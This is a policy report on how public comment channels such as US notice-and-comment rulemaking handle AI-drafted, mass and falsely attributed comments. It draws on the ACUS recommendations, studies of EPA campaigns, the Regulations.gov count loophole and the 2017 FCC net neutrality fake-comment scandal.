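# Keeping human preferences legible when petitioners and officials both delegate to AI agents

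## What changes when petitioners and officials both hand their letters to machines?

A *representation channel* is a standing route that a government keeps for people to tell officials what they want. For example, a citizen can write to a legislator, object to a neighbour's building plans, or comment on an agency's proposed regulation. The *petitioner* is the person in whose name a message is sent, whoever or whatever wrote it. The *official* is the human who decides after receiving the messages, or who answers for the decision.

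Petitioners and officials now both use AI. Petitioners ask chatbots to draft their letters, and they can also give the whole job to an *AI agent*, which is software built on a language model that takes steps for someone, such as drafting, sending, sorting or answering messages. Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

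Officials delegated their reading long before AI. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, points out that agencies frequently hire contractors to read and summarise comments, and that AI changes the scale and speed of this delegation. It is newer for petitioners and officials to delegate at the same time. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida worries that the process could then become a pretense, with machines "speaking" to other machines. Whether it does depends on what such an exchange can still show about what real people want.

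### How notice and comment works

The best-documented channel is American federal rulemaking. Congress gives agencies the power to write regulations, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the procedure they must follow (5 U.S.C. § 553).

The agency first publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice cites the agency's legal authority and gives either the text of the rule or a description of the issues. Then the agency must give "interested persons" a chance to submit "written data, views, or arguments". Anyone may do so. The comment period usually runs 30 to 60 days, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), and can run to 180 or more for complex rules. Most agencies prefer electronic comments, typically through the website Regulations.gov, and they keep the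 comments and supporting documents for each rule in a public file called a docket. Finally, after considering "the relevant matter presented", the agency publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. (There are exceptions, among them military and foreign affairs, and cases where the agency has good cause to skip the comment stage.)

Section 553 does not expressly require agencies to answer commenters; the courts created that duty. Levin writes in the Yale Law Journal's Forum that for decades judges considered an agency's replies only when deciding whether the rule itself was arbitrary. Then, in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the Supreme Court described a procedural duty to "consider and respond to significant comments". If an agency ignores a serious point raised in a comment, a future litigant can use that omission to challenge the rule. The post on Notice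 & Comment describes preserving arguments for litigation as the main way industry and interest groups use the process.

The number of comments matters much less. The Office of the Federal Register says the process is not like a ballot initiative, and an agency may not base its final rule on the number of comments for and against it. The *Commenter's Checklist* from Regulations.gov says a single well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. Agencies publish about 3,700 proposed rules a year, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, but *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) found that participation rarely reaches six figures.

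A comment can matter even if it offers only a preference, with no data or legal argument. The statute lists "views" alongside data, and The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* relies on that word to argue that agencies cannot legally refuse to consider comments that express only a view. Many rules depend on questions of value that expert data alone will not settle, such as how much a nearby accessible bathroom matters to the dignity of a wheelchair user, or how an agency that manages public land should balance scenery against mining.

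Officials can consider a view without following it. The same essay describes a Clinton-era rulemaking on switches for turning off airbags, in which people wrote in with largely unfounded fears about airbags and wanted to be free to deactivate them. The Department of Transportation held focus groups, declined to authorise widespread deactivation and chose a public information campaign. It still learned from the letters what people believed about airbags.

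Other channels have far fewer legal rules. Constituent mail goes to a legislator's office, where staff sort and answer it and the legislator decides how much weight to give it. Planning objections go to a local authority, which invites neighbours to comment on a building application before deciding on it.

### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that studies how agencies work and recommends improvements. In ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), it defined the three kinds of comment in the title:

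- *Mass comments* arrive in large volumes from members of the public. They include organised submissions of identical or nearly identical text, and an organised effort of that sort is a *mass comment campaign*.
- *Computer-generated comments* are those whose substance comes from software and not from a human.
- *Falsely attributed comments* carry the names of people who did not submit them.

Knowing that comments are "mass", "computer-generated" or "falsely attributed" does not establish whether the other two labels apply, so it is a mistake to group them all as "fake comments", as people often do. "Mass" describes how many comments there are and how alike they look, "computer-generated" describes who or what composed the words, and "falsely attributed" describes whether the named person sent them.

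When thousands of labour union members send the same form letter, it is a mass comment. It is not computer-generated, because a human wrote it, or falsely attributed, because each member meant to send it. The Regulatory Review essay defends such letters, arguing that companies also pay professionals to draft their comments and that what matters is whether the text communicates the individual's views.

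A machine can do the drafting just as honestly. In *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024), Richard Revesz, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, listed helping a newcomer draft a comment among the ways generative AI might aid commenters. Global Research, a firm that analyses consultation responses, reports in *What do we do when ChatGPT writes in?* (2025) that submitters increasingly use ChatGPT to organise their ideas and write them up. American law does not obviously prohibit this. *Robotic rulemaking*, published by Brookings, notes that the statute requires only that the commenter be a "person", and a person can submit a comment no matter what drafted it.

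ACUS counts a comment as computer-generated when software produced its substance, while Revesz counts any comment that a computer tool generated "in part or in full". If a retired plumber dictates six points and asks a chatbot to tidy them up, the comment is computer-generated by Revesz's definition but probably not by ACUS's. The ACUS definition is more useful because it depends on where the content came from.

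Letters can be forged without a computer. In June 2009, as the US House of Representatives was about to vote on a climate bill, members of Congress received more than a dozen fraudulent letters questioning it. *Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation* (2010), the record of a later hearing by the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, describes their origin. A coal industry coalition directed its public relations firm, the Hawthorn Group, to organise a grassroots campaign. Hawthorn turned to Bonner & Associates, a company with experience in generating letters. Bonner hired a temporary worker, who within hours had produced five letters purporting to be from the Charlottesville chapter of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. Lobbyists had written the text, and the letterhead and signatures were fake. Bonner admitted that it had not confirmed the letters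 were authentic before sending them. It discovered the fraud days before the vote and fired the worker, but nobody told the affected members until weeks afterwards.

The 2009 case involved only a dozen letters, all written by people, and its structure has nothing to do with AI. A coalition, two firms and a temp stood between the supposed petitioner and the official, and the supposed petitioner was not the one who started the process. This report calls such a sequence of people, firms and AI agents a *delegation chain*, and each handover in it a *hop*.

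All three kinds can also appear together, as they did in a 2017 docket on internet regulation. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), which grew out of research for ACUS, uses that docket as its main example but concludes that such comments were not a crisis "at this time". The article appeared some months before ChatGPT's public release, so its conclusion may not hold for machine-written text that is fluent, varied and easy to produce.

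### What a message can be evidence of

Asking whether a comment is "real" bundles several questions together. A message to an official can be evidence of five separate facts:

1. A real person exists behind the name.
2. That person authorised the message.
3. They take a particular side.
4. They care to a certain degree.
5. They know something relevant, or have reasons for what they think.

The first is less secure than it sounds. American law does not require commenters to identify themselves, and GAO found that agencies have no duty to verify the identity of those who do. Federal Times' *How government lags in the who's who of public comments* (2019) quotes an official report that a person could submit a comment by entering "Anonymous Anonymous", or a single letter in each required field of the form.

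Comment totals can be less reliable than individual comments. Until September 2026, the Regulations.gov form asked anyone attaching a file whether it held comments from more than one person and, if so, how many. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that the site accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the docket's public count. When they tried this on a land management docket, the count rose from 310 to over a million by the following day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a White House proposal about federal grants, when the true figure was a little over 164,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, has since removed the question. Even the corrected figure counts submissions, and one person can submit more than once.

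The Charlottesville letters show that the first fact can be true without the second. A congressional aide could have looked up the NAACP chapter, found that it existed and been satisfied, but the chapter had not authorised any letter.

A message can also show which side it supports while leaving the earlier facts in doubt. Candice Miller, a representative from Michigan, told the same hearing that her office had received about 10,000 letters, faxes, calls and emails on the climate bill, and that roughly 70 percent opposed it. She added that some of them made you wonder what group was behind them. Her tally could not show the fourth fact, which is how many of the senders would have minded much if the bill had passed.

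The fifth fact sometimes depends on the first two. If an anonymous comment points out an arithmetic error in an agency's cost estimate, the agency can check the arithmetic without knowing who sent the comment. But personal testimony depends on who is giving it. The Regulatory Review essay gives the example of a commenter on disability rules who uses a prosthetic leg, which surely should matter to the agency. If no such person exists, the testimony is worth little or nothing. ACUS similarly warns that false attribution lowers a comment's value, especially when the commenter claims knowledge of a situation.

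So different officials need different facts. An agency looking for errors in its proposal can do a lot with the fifth alone, while a legislator who wants to know how people in the district feel needs the first four and can manage without much of the fifth.

A preference is *legible* when an official can read it correctly and can check it with the person who holds it. An unsigned comment may improve a rule, but the preference in it is not legible because the official has no one to ask what it meant. A signed form letter with a working phone number is easy to check, but the official may still misread it if the form offered only "support" and "oppose" and the signer held some other view.

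### Ana and the heat pumps

Suppose Ana is a tenant in a city whose housing board has proposed that landlords replace gas boilers with heat pumps. The board takes written comments before it votes, much as a federal agency would. Ana asks the AI assistant on her phone to tell the board that she does not mind heat pumps, but she cannot pay more rent or go a week without hot water during the installation.

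This message covers all five facts. Ana exists, and she has asked for her view to go to the board. She accepts the rule on two conditions. She cares a great deal about those conditions but not much about the heat pumps. Her reasons come from her own budget and bathroom, which she knows better than the board does.

Her words then travel to the board member who will vote:

1. Ana speaks to her assistant, which turns the remark into a written comment.
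2. The assistant enters the comment on a campaign platform, a website where a tenants' group collects comments on the proposal.
3. The platform submits Ana's comment to the board's docket along with several thousand others.
4. The board's staff run a sorting tool over the docket. It groups similar comments and labels each one by topic and position.
5. A language model turns the sorted groups into a two-page summary.
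6. The board member reads the summary before the vote.

Ana took part in only the first of these six hops. If the platform has given the comments a common wording, hers belongs to a mass comment campaign. Whether it is computer-generated in ACUS's sense depends on how much of the substance the assistant supplied. Whether it is falsely attributed is harder to say, because Ana asked her assistant to tell the board but never saw the text sent under her name.

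## What did agencies learn from form-letter campaigns?

Long before chatbots, American agencies were handling mass comment campaigns like the one Ana's comment may be part of. People who sign a form letter are putting their names to someone else's words, so agencies had to decide how much weight to give those signatures and whether it matters that thousands of people signed.

### From the organiser's draft to the docket

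A campaign begins when an organisation, such as an environmental group or a trade association, writes a short comment on a proposed rule. These comments averaged 223 words on rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?*, a GW Regulatory Studies Center research summary by Prasad.

The organisation emails the text to its supporters or puts it on a web page. A supporter reads it, types a name and clicks. Brookings' *More than spam?* contrasts this with the recent past, when commenters had to find a paper copy of the Federal Register and post a letter. Some sponsors suggest that supporters add a personal experience or a scientific fact, and Prasad notes that a few comments do include one.

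The comments then go to the agency, singly or in bulk. A campaign's own system can submit them directly through Regulations.gov's programming interface. Staff at some agencies run *de-duplication* software over the docket, which groups comments with the same or similar wording so an official can read one copy per group. The agency may post only that copy, and it records how many arrived. For example, the docket for EPA's Waters of the United States rule, whose comment period closed in October 2026, lists 121,798 comments received but only 2,095 posted. Marcum and Haddad found that EPA had posted 47 records on the rule that each stood for a whole campaign, which probably explains much of the gap.

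Someone else writes a form letter before the petitioner is involved, as happened with the forged Charlottesville letters. But in a genuine campaign, the petitioner then sees the text and chooses to send it.

Most campaigns are small. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that EPA campaigns drew 10,487 submissions on average, but the median was 408, and only two of 1,244 passed 500,000. *Public Pressure*, a study of millions of comments, linked individual comments to campaigns using the text-matching methods used to detect plagiarism. It found that public interest organisations had mobilised most of the comments, and that narrow private interests and front groups were behind far fewer. However, launching a campaign takes resources, so a few large advocacy organisations dominate.

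Those organisations want more than to get comments into the docket. A comment period gives them a deadline and a reason to explain the rule to their members, and members who send a form letter may later agree to speak at a hearing.

### Grouping, signing and displaying the copies

*Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report to ACUS by the political scientist Steven Balla and six co-authors, describes how agencies cope with these comments. It draws on interviews with staff at EPA, the Department of Transportation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the General Services Administration, but does not present them as a representative sample. According to the report, large batches of near-identical comments take up staff time, and it can be hard to extract useful information from them. The report also warns that such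 comments can damage the public's view of whether a rule is legitimate.

ACUS adopted Recommendation 2021-1 that June. No agency has to follow it. The text, in the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), gives this advice on mass comments:

- The General Services Administration should provide a common de-duplication tool, which agencies may modify or replace.
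- Agencies may invite organisers to send one comment with many signatures instead of thousands of copies.
- Agencies may post one example of a set of identical comments, or only the passages that differ.
- Any total an agency reports should still include the copies. If resources permit, the agency should also say how many of the comments were identical.

De-duplication has a legal basis. According to an earlier ACUS recommendation quoted by Texifter, a software vendor, the statute requires agencies to consider every comment but does not require a person to read every identical copy.

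Posting only one copy of each form letter makes a docket much easier to search, but a supporter then cannot look up her own comment. ACUS advised agencies to take this into account and to explain publicly how people can confirm that a comment arrived. This matters for legibility because a petitioner who can find the message under her name can object if someone altered it or sent it without asking her. If the agency doesn't post the message, she may never know it exists.

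### Why matching text was useful

De-duplication software finds copies by matching their text, and officials can tell from the matching text where the words came from. If 408 letters arrive with the same three paragraphs, an official can see that one organisation wrote the argument and 408 people put their names to it, even if nobody discloses the coordination. The official also knows to read the argument once, on its merits, and to treat the names as separate, weaker evidence.

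In terms of the five facts, a form letter shows plainly which side the signer takes, but little about how much she cares. The knowledge in it comes from the organisation, unless the signer added something of her own. Matching text doesn't prove that the signers exist or that they clicked "send", and organisers of forged campaigns have exploited this. But the matching text did stop officials from mistaking one argument for hundreds of independent ones.

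Hiding a campaign used to be laborious because the organiser had to produce many different letters. A language model can now reword every copy with almost no effort from the organiser, so de-duplication software has much less matching text to detect.

In 2021, ACUS was already less confident about computer-generated comments than about form letters. It asked agencies to flag those they had identified "to the extent feasible", and it listed telling them apart from human writing as a particular problem. Software can find form letters by comparing the comments in a docket, but that method doesn't detect a one-off comment written by a machine.

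If the tenants' group offers Ana only a single text supporting the rule, the board never receives her conditions about rent and hot water. If she can add a sentence about them, posting only the passages that differ, as ACUS suggests, would make it easy to find. But if the software treats her comment as a near-duplicate and staff read only one representative copy, they will miss the only part that came from her.

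### Do agencies change rules in response?

In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues (2019) studied more than 1,000 campaigns on EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. They coded the content of each campaign, other commenters' submissions, and the proposed and final rules.

Campaign letters mostly convey sentiment for or against a rule. By contrast, one consumer advocacy group sent EPA 16 pages of data, analysis and specific recommendations during the rulemaking on the Clean Power Plan, the Obama-era rule on power plant emissions. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says research on comments suggests that agencies focus on sophisticated submissions, and a 223-word letter rarely gives staff a particular clause to reconsider.

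A more recent study measured responses clause by clause. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, started from the fact that a long rule contains many separate *obligations*, such as a deadline, an emissions threshold or a duty to report. An agency can keep one and rewrite the next, so asking whether "the rule" changed hides most of what happened. They proceeded as follows:

1. They chose 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, with 70,075 comments whose text they could analyse.
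2. They used a grammar parser and a language model to extract the obligations from each proposed and final rule. The 29 rulemakings that yielded usable results contained 12,243 proposed obligations.
3. A language model judged which comments addressed which obligations, and whether each comment supported the obligation, opposed it or asked for a modification.
4. They compared the proposed and final wording to see whether EPA had kept, edited, modified or dropped each obligation.

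Commenters addressed only 684 of the obligations, or 5.6 percent. EPA revised 69.0 percent of those that drew five or more commenters, against 51.5 percent of the rest. Much of that difference may reflect which rulemakings attract comments rather than EPA's responsiveness to them. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. The interval includes 1, so there may be no association. Most of the obligations that EPA revised had drawn no comments.

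About a third of the comments that addressed an obligation belonged to clusters of near-identical form letters. Counting each cluster once did not weaken the overall association, limited as it is, so duplicate letters were not inflating it.

The direction of the comments made no clear difference either. EPA revised 62.3 percent of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3 percent of those with at least one supporter. If the agency were adding up preferences, it would probably have revised the opposed obligations more often. This test is rough because some obligations appear in both groups, and "revised" covers any change, not just those opponents asked for.

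A third result is that, among heavily discussed obligations that EPA changed, 87 percent of those with only editorial changes had drawn comments mostly from organisations, against 57 percent of those with substantive changes. Fan and Yao do not claim that individuals win bigger changes. The association was again inconclusive within a rulemaking, only 15 obligations had just editorial changes, and they had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. They think organisations and individuals mostly take part in different rulemakings.

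The study counts a comment only if it addresses a specific obligation, and a letter that just reads "please adopt this rule" probably addresses none. A hundred thousand such letters might make an agency bolder or more cautious about issuing the rule at all, but the study's clause-by-clause comparison would not detect that effect.

Agencies also acknowledge far more comments than they act on. Fan and Yao cite work by Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that when agencies cited a comment, they made no change to the rule's text in response roughly two-thirds of the time.

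### Are comments votes or reasons?

A footnote in Recommendation 2021-1 states that the recommendation does not address what consideration, "if any", agencies should give to the number of comments on each side of an issue. Three of ACUS's senior fellows filed statements on the question.

Richard Pierce argued that mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments all stem from the same mistaken public belief, that rulemaking is a plebiscite. In the statement that ACUS published, he says comments that merely declare support or opposition have no value in an agency's decision. Courts ask whether the agency addressed the well-supported points and explained its choice in light of the evidence. According to Pierce, every scholar who has studied the matter has concluded that the number of comments is not a reliable measure of public opinion. The campaigns also make it harder for agencies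 and courts to find the comments that contain evidence.

Randolph May, who had taken part in every FCC proceeding on internet regulation for fifteen years, agreed. In the 2017 round, May had seen some 22 million comments often overwhelm the filing system and make it nearly impossible to search for the ones that contained data. May also pointed out that both sides spent enormous sums on generating comments, which they would hardly have done unless they expected the count to affect the result.

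Officials have given campaigners some reason to think that numbers matter. *Critics Hear E.P.A.'s Voice in 'Public Comments'* (Lipton and Davenport, 2015) reported that EPA's head, Gina McCarthy, told a Senate committee that the agency had received more than a million comments on a water rule and that nearly 90 percent were in favour. Critics replied that EPA had helped to manufacture that result. An agency can't expect campaigners to believe that comment counts don't matter if it cites only the favourable ones.

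Defenders of mass comments are concerned that agencies will go from refusing to count form letters to ignoring them. Most do not want a vote, and an essay from the Center for Progressive Reform says that no one argues rulemaking could be a plebiscite. While ACUS was considering guidelines, more than 80 organisations and individuals wrote to it in protest. According to Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, they worried that the recommendations could delegitimise mass comments.

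Nina Mendelson, the third senior fellow, made this case most carefully. Whether the public's views matter depends on the statute. When an agency decides whether an animal is endangered, it must assess the animal's habitat and chances of survival, and public affection for the species is not directly relevant. Other decisions depend partly on what people will accept. In the early 2000s the Coast Guard decided to create live-fire zones for weapons practice in the Great Lakes. It considered the plan justified and the risk minimal, but eventually abandoned it. Mendelson thinks that if the Coast Guard had seriously sought comments, it would have detected the substantial public resistance. Agencies also cannot assume that organised groups speak for everyone. Unions, for instance, represent only about a tenth of American wage workers.

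Someone on Pierce's side can accept all of this and still object to counting. Once the Coast Guard knows from one letter that boaters object to live fire, the ten-thousandth copy only raises the count, which depends heavily on the size of the organiser's mailing list. The finding in *Public Pressure* that a few large organisations dominate supports the objection.

Mendelson argues that a large number of similar comments can be useful even if it doesn't measure public opinion. It can be a "yellow flag", a reason for the agency to contact the communities concerned and find out why people hold the view and how strongly. At a minimum, the agency should acknowledge and answer such comments, even briefly, but it can still decide that other considerations outweigh them.

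Mendelson's position seems stronger because it treats the number of comments only as a sign that something is worth looking into. Pierce is right that an agency cannot tell from 50,000 form letters what share of the public agrees with them, but looking into the issue is much less trouble for an agency than being surprised later. Fan and Yao likewise suggest that comments may work partly by drawing attention to the obligations that matter to a sizable group, though their within-rulemaking results are too uncertain to establish this.

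### A total that anyone could inflate

A count can serve as a yellow flag only if it is roughly right. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the count on Regulations.gov, because the form asked how many people a comment represented and the site accepted whatever number the sender entered. The field was useful because an organiser who follows ACUS's advice and sends one comment with 5,000 signatures needs a way to report that 5,000 people are behind it.

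Marcum and Haddad compared copies of the site's code saved by the Internet Archive to find out when the flaw disappeared. The question was on the form at 12:15 p.m. on 4 September and gone by 3:14 p.m. On 10 September the site began describing its total as the number of submissions received, "including unpublished".

The dockets still show the old totals, with 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted for the land management docket from the test, and 496,606 received for the White House grants proposal. To see whether other people had used the field this way, Marcum and Haddad took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025 and compared the comments received with the comments posted. Most of the figures matched closely. But a maintenance order for a single Airbus model, which would usually draw a handful of comments, showed 656,575 received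 and four posted. A Copyright Office rule about paying royalties online showed 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that anyone inflated these figures, but they could not think of another explanation.

A reader of the docket would struggle to tell these cases from legitimate ones such as EPA's water rule, which has a gap of almost 120,000, apparently because the agency posts one letter for each campaign. If agencies reported the number of identical comments separately, as ACUS advises, outsiders could see how much of a gap the copies explain.

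The repair may give organisers who want a high submission count a reason to send separate copies of a letter, which ACUS hoped to avoid. The site now counts submissions, so a joint letter with 5,000 signatures presumably adds one to the total, while 5,000 separate copies add 5,000.

### A few dockets hold most of the comments

Only a small number of rulemaking dockets attract floods of this kind. Marcum and Paine analysed 19.77 million published comments in 62,432 dockets. The average is about 317 comments per docket, but it is misleading because the distribution is *heavy-tailed*: a few dockets attract enormous responses.

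The distribution roughly follows a power law, in which the share of dockets with more than *x* comments is proportional to *x* raised to a negative power. If that power were −1, dockets with more than 100,000 comments would be a tenth as common as dockets with more than 10,000. Under a bell curve centred on a few hundred comments, dockets of either size would practically never occur. A strict power law does not fit recent years, and a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve, fits the tail about as well as a power law does. Under both distributions, very large dockets are rare but account for many of the comments.

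The tail is also getting heavier. Published comments averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. Marcum and Paine say an increase in dockets does not explain the rise. They advise caution with the figures before 2007, when agencies were still moving onto the site. The data leave out agencies with their own systems, including the FCC, whose 2017 docket received more comments than the whole dataset contains.

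So most officials who run a rulemaking can still read everything they receive, but a few receive far more than they can read. Those few have the strongest reason to hand the reading to software, and their dockets also attract the most press coverage and organised campaigns.

ACUS is now returning to the subject. In October 2026 it published a request for comments on how agencies process public comments. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) sets out the questions that the underlying project will examine:

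- How do agencies receive comments and make them available to staff, contractors and the public?
- How do they analyse what the comments say and develop responses?
- How do they organise this work, and what part do contractors play?
- How do they buy and use technology, including AI, at each stage?

Replies are due by 28 December 2026, according to the list of related notices on PolicyRisk's *Administrative Conference Adopts Three Recommendations for Better Government* (2025). The project's consultants will present their work to a full meeting of ACUS in December 2027 or June 2028. Until then, agencies that use AI to read their dockets have only ACUS's 2021 recommendation on mass comments, whose main tool is software that looks for matching text.

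## How were millions of comments to a US regulator faked in 2017?

The 2017 docket that Randolph May found nearly impossible to search was about *net neutrality*, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The FCC adopted rules to protect it in 2015, under President Obama, and in spring 2017 its new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed to repeal them. The public could comment from 27 April to 30 August, according to Pew Research Center (2017). In December the commissioners voted three to two for repeal.

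The New York Attorney General's office investigated the comments for several years and published its findings in May 2021. It concluded that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, and Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments on FCC* give the breakdown:

- More than 8.5 million comments for repeal used real people's names and details without their consent. They came from a campaign that the broadband industry funded.
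- More than 7.7 million comments against repeal used invented names. A 19-year-old college student in California submitted them with automated software.
- Another 1.6 million or so also opposed repeal under false identities, and many gave mailing addresses outside the US. Investigators did not identify who sent them.

About 8.5 million fake comments supported repeal and 9.3 million opposed it, together outnumbering the genuine comments by roughly four to one. Because the fakes were split almost evenly, the totals made opinion look much more divided than it was among genuine commenters, who probably opposed repeal by a wide margin. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* (2019), the most detailed journalistic investigation of the case, cites the data scientist Jeff Kao, who set aside comments that looked like duplicates or prewritten text and estimated that 99.7 percent of the rest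 supported keeping the rules. People who write their own comments are not a random sample of the public, so his estimate does not measure public opinion as a whole.

The student's comments failed on the most basic of the five facts, because the names did not belong to real people. The industry campaign mostly used the names of real people who had not authorised the comments. If the FCC had looked up every name and address, it would have caught the student's comments but accepted most of the industry's fakes.

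### What the industry was buying

Common Dreams (2021) reported that Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast, ran the $4.2 million campaign. The group wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments on the Year of Vote to* quotes an email to the group's executive committee in which a broadband executive, a former FCC chair, wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

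In December 2017 the FCC's general counsel wrote to the New York Attorney General that the agency does not make policy by tallying comments, according to MediaPost's *Broadband Industry Financed Phony Comments Against Net Neutrality*. The funders evidently thought a large number of comments would still be useful in public argument.

The campaign's budget comes to about 49 cents per fake comment. That was meant to cover finding a stranger, presenting the issue to them and getting permission to use their name. The work went to *lead generators*, firms that collect and sell people's contact details. According to Good Authority's *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality*, businesses have long lobbied by hiring go-between firms to mobilise the public.

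Nearly 80 percent of the comments were supposed to come from *co-registration*, in which a website offers visitors a reward for their personal information and also asks them to agree to something else, in this case to join the campaign against net neutrality. The firm then uses the details of anyone who agrees to create a comment. According to Law & Crime, the rewards included discounted children's films and free trials of male enhancement products. The other 20 percent or so of the comments were supposed to come from online advertisements.

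Nearly every lead generator made up the responses instead of asking people. Even if the firms had done all this honestly, the comments would have been weak evidence. Someone who ticks a box while signing up for a gift card may have taken a side, but an official learns almost nothing about how much they care.

### From Broadband for America to LCX Digital

One of the campaign's delegation chains is unusually well documented. The Attorney General's office described its structure in 2021 without naming the intermediary firms, which BuzzFeed News had identified in 2019.

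Broadband for America hired Century Strategies, a consultancy run by the political strategist Ralph Reed, to work on the campaign. Broadband for America knew what the consultancy told it and could see how many comments were coming in.

Century Strategies hired Media Bridge, a political consultancy in Virginia. Reed's lawyer told BuzzFeed News that Century Strategies had directed its partners to collect each person's name, address, email and phone number. The lawyer said the vendors had assured the firm that they checked all names and addresses against public databases. The lawyer called any suggestion that Reed or the firm knowingly used people's names without permission false and defamatory.

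Media Bridge's job was to produce and submit comments in bulk. It told prospective clients on its website that spending a million dollars would most likely get them a million or more people advocating their position. It hired LCX Digital to find such people, then uploaded the comments to the FCC under its own email address. Media Bridge denied any comment fraud. It said it had submitted the comments openly, with contact information in case of problems, and that all such campaigns rely on data that individuals enter.

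LCX was a small advertising company in California, and the only firm in the chain that was supposed to deal with the public. It said it could advertise online and collect people's names, contact details and consent. It then reported that more than 1.5 million people had agreed to have comments filed in their names.

Investigators found that none of the people whose names LCX supplied had agreed to the comments. According to their account, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign" That Spawned Millions Of Fake* (2021), LCX copied about 1.4 million identities from records stolen in a data breach and dumped online in 2016. For most of the rest, about 100,000, it reused information it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier.

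At the end of the chain, the FCC received a file of names, addresses, email addresses and comments. It could see that Media Bridge had uploaded the file, but nothing in the file came from the people named.

The checks that Century Strategies described could not have caught this. Looking up a name and address in a public database only shows that the person exists, so a stolen list of real people would pass. But one of the intermediary companies could have noticed the reused names, because LCX had given it the same ones the year before. Comparing the two files would have turned up 100,000 people who had apparently signed up twice.

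### A middle company that certified consent

Another company, Ifficient, was an intermediary in a different chain. According to Troutman Pepper's *Colorado AG Settles With Marketing Company for Privacy Violations* (2023), it was supposed to show consumers a form letter and ask them to endorse it by giving their names and addresses. Instead, it bought names and addresses from unrelated campaigns.

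The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado marketing company to pay state after violating consumer privacy rights* (2023) describes what Ifficient knew. Two of its vendors supplied names without the consumers' knowledge or consent, and Ifficient knew this when it took them. It then told its client that every consumer had expressly consented, and the client paid it for each name. New York puts the number of fake responses at more than 840,000. (Colorado's announcement describes roughly that many people as Coloradans, which would be about one in seven residents of the state. It has probably mistaken the company's total for a local figure.)

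Ifficient gave its client a list of names and a statement that the people on it had agreed, which is what an honest supplier would also have provided.

### Why the funders were not held responsible

The Attorney General's office had no evidence that the funders or their lobbyists had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, according to Law & Crime. It therefore did not find that they had broken New York law. The lack of evidence does not establish that they knew nothing.

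In early May 2017, soon after the campaign began submitting comments, people told reporters that comments had appeared under their names without their consent. Broadband for America and its lobbying firm discussed and linked to these press reports in emails, but continued the campaign. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that investigators blamed a lack of oversight of the lead generators. *Millions of fake comments give a glimpse of the telecom industry's dark* (Williams, 2021) quotes the investigators' criticism of the organisers for hiding the industry's involvement and "paying dubious vendors for volume rather than quality".

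LCX's history might have worried a careful client. A co-founder who sued for a share of its profits in 2011 had testified that the company was "completely fraudulent". According to the co-founder, LCX made its money by buying personal information and passing it off as details that people had volunteered. The co-founder had a grievance, and the case settled before trial, but investigators later found much the same method in the FCC campaign.

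Nobody in the chain had a financial reason to check whether the comments were real. LCX and Media Bridge made money by delivering large numbers of comments, and the funders wanted a large total to cite. Fabricated comments served all of them as well as real ones until somebody complained.

### What exposed the fraud

In May 2017 dozens of Americans complained that someone had used their identities to file comments, according to Gizmodo. That month the advocacy group Fight for the Future set up a website where people could search the docket for their own names. Sarah Reeves of Eugene, Oregon, found a comment in the name of her mother, who had died more than a year before it was posted. She also found one in her own name that opposed net neutrality, which she strongly supported. The FCC offered no way to remove either comment.

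Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator, and Ruben Gallego, a Democratic representative, also said they had not written the comments filed under their names, which argued against their party's position. The Attorney General's office found a comment filed under the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

These cases prove that some comments were forged, but not how many. Media Bridge replied that every campaign picks up some comments under the names of dead people, politicians and Star Wars characters. That explanation is plausible for a handful of comments, so investigators needed evidence about the whole batch.

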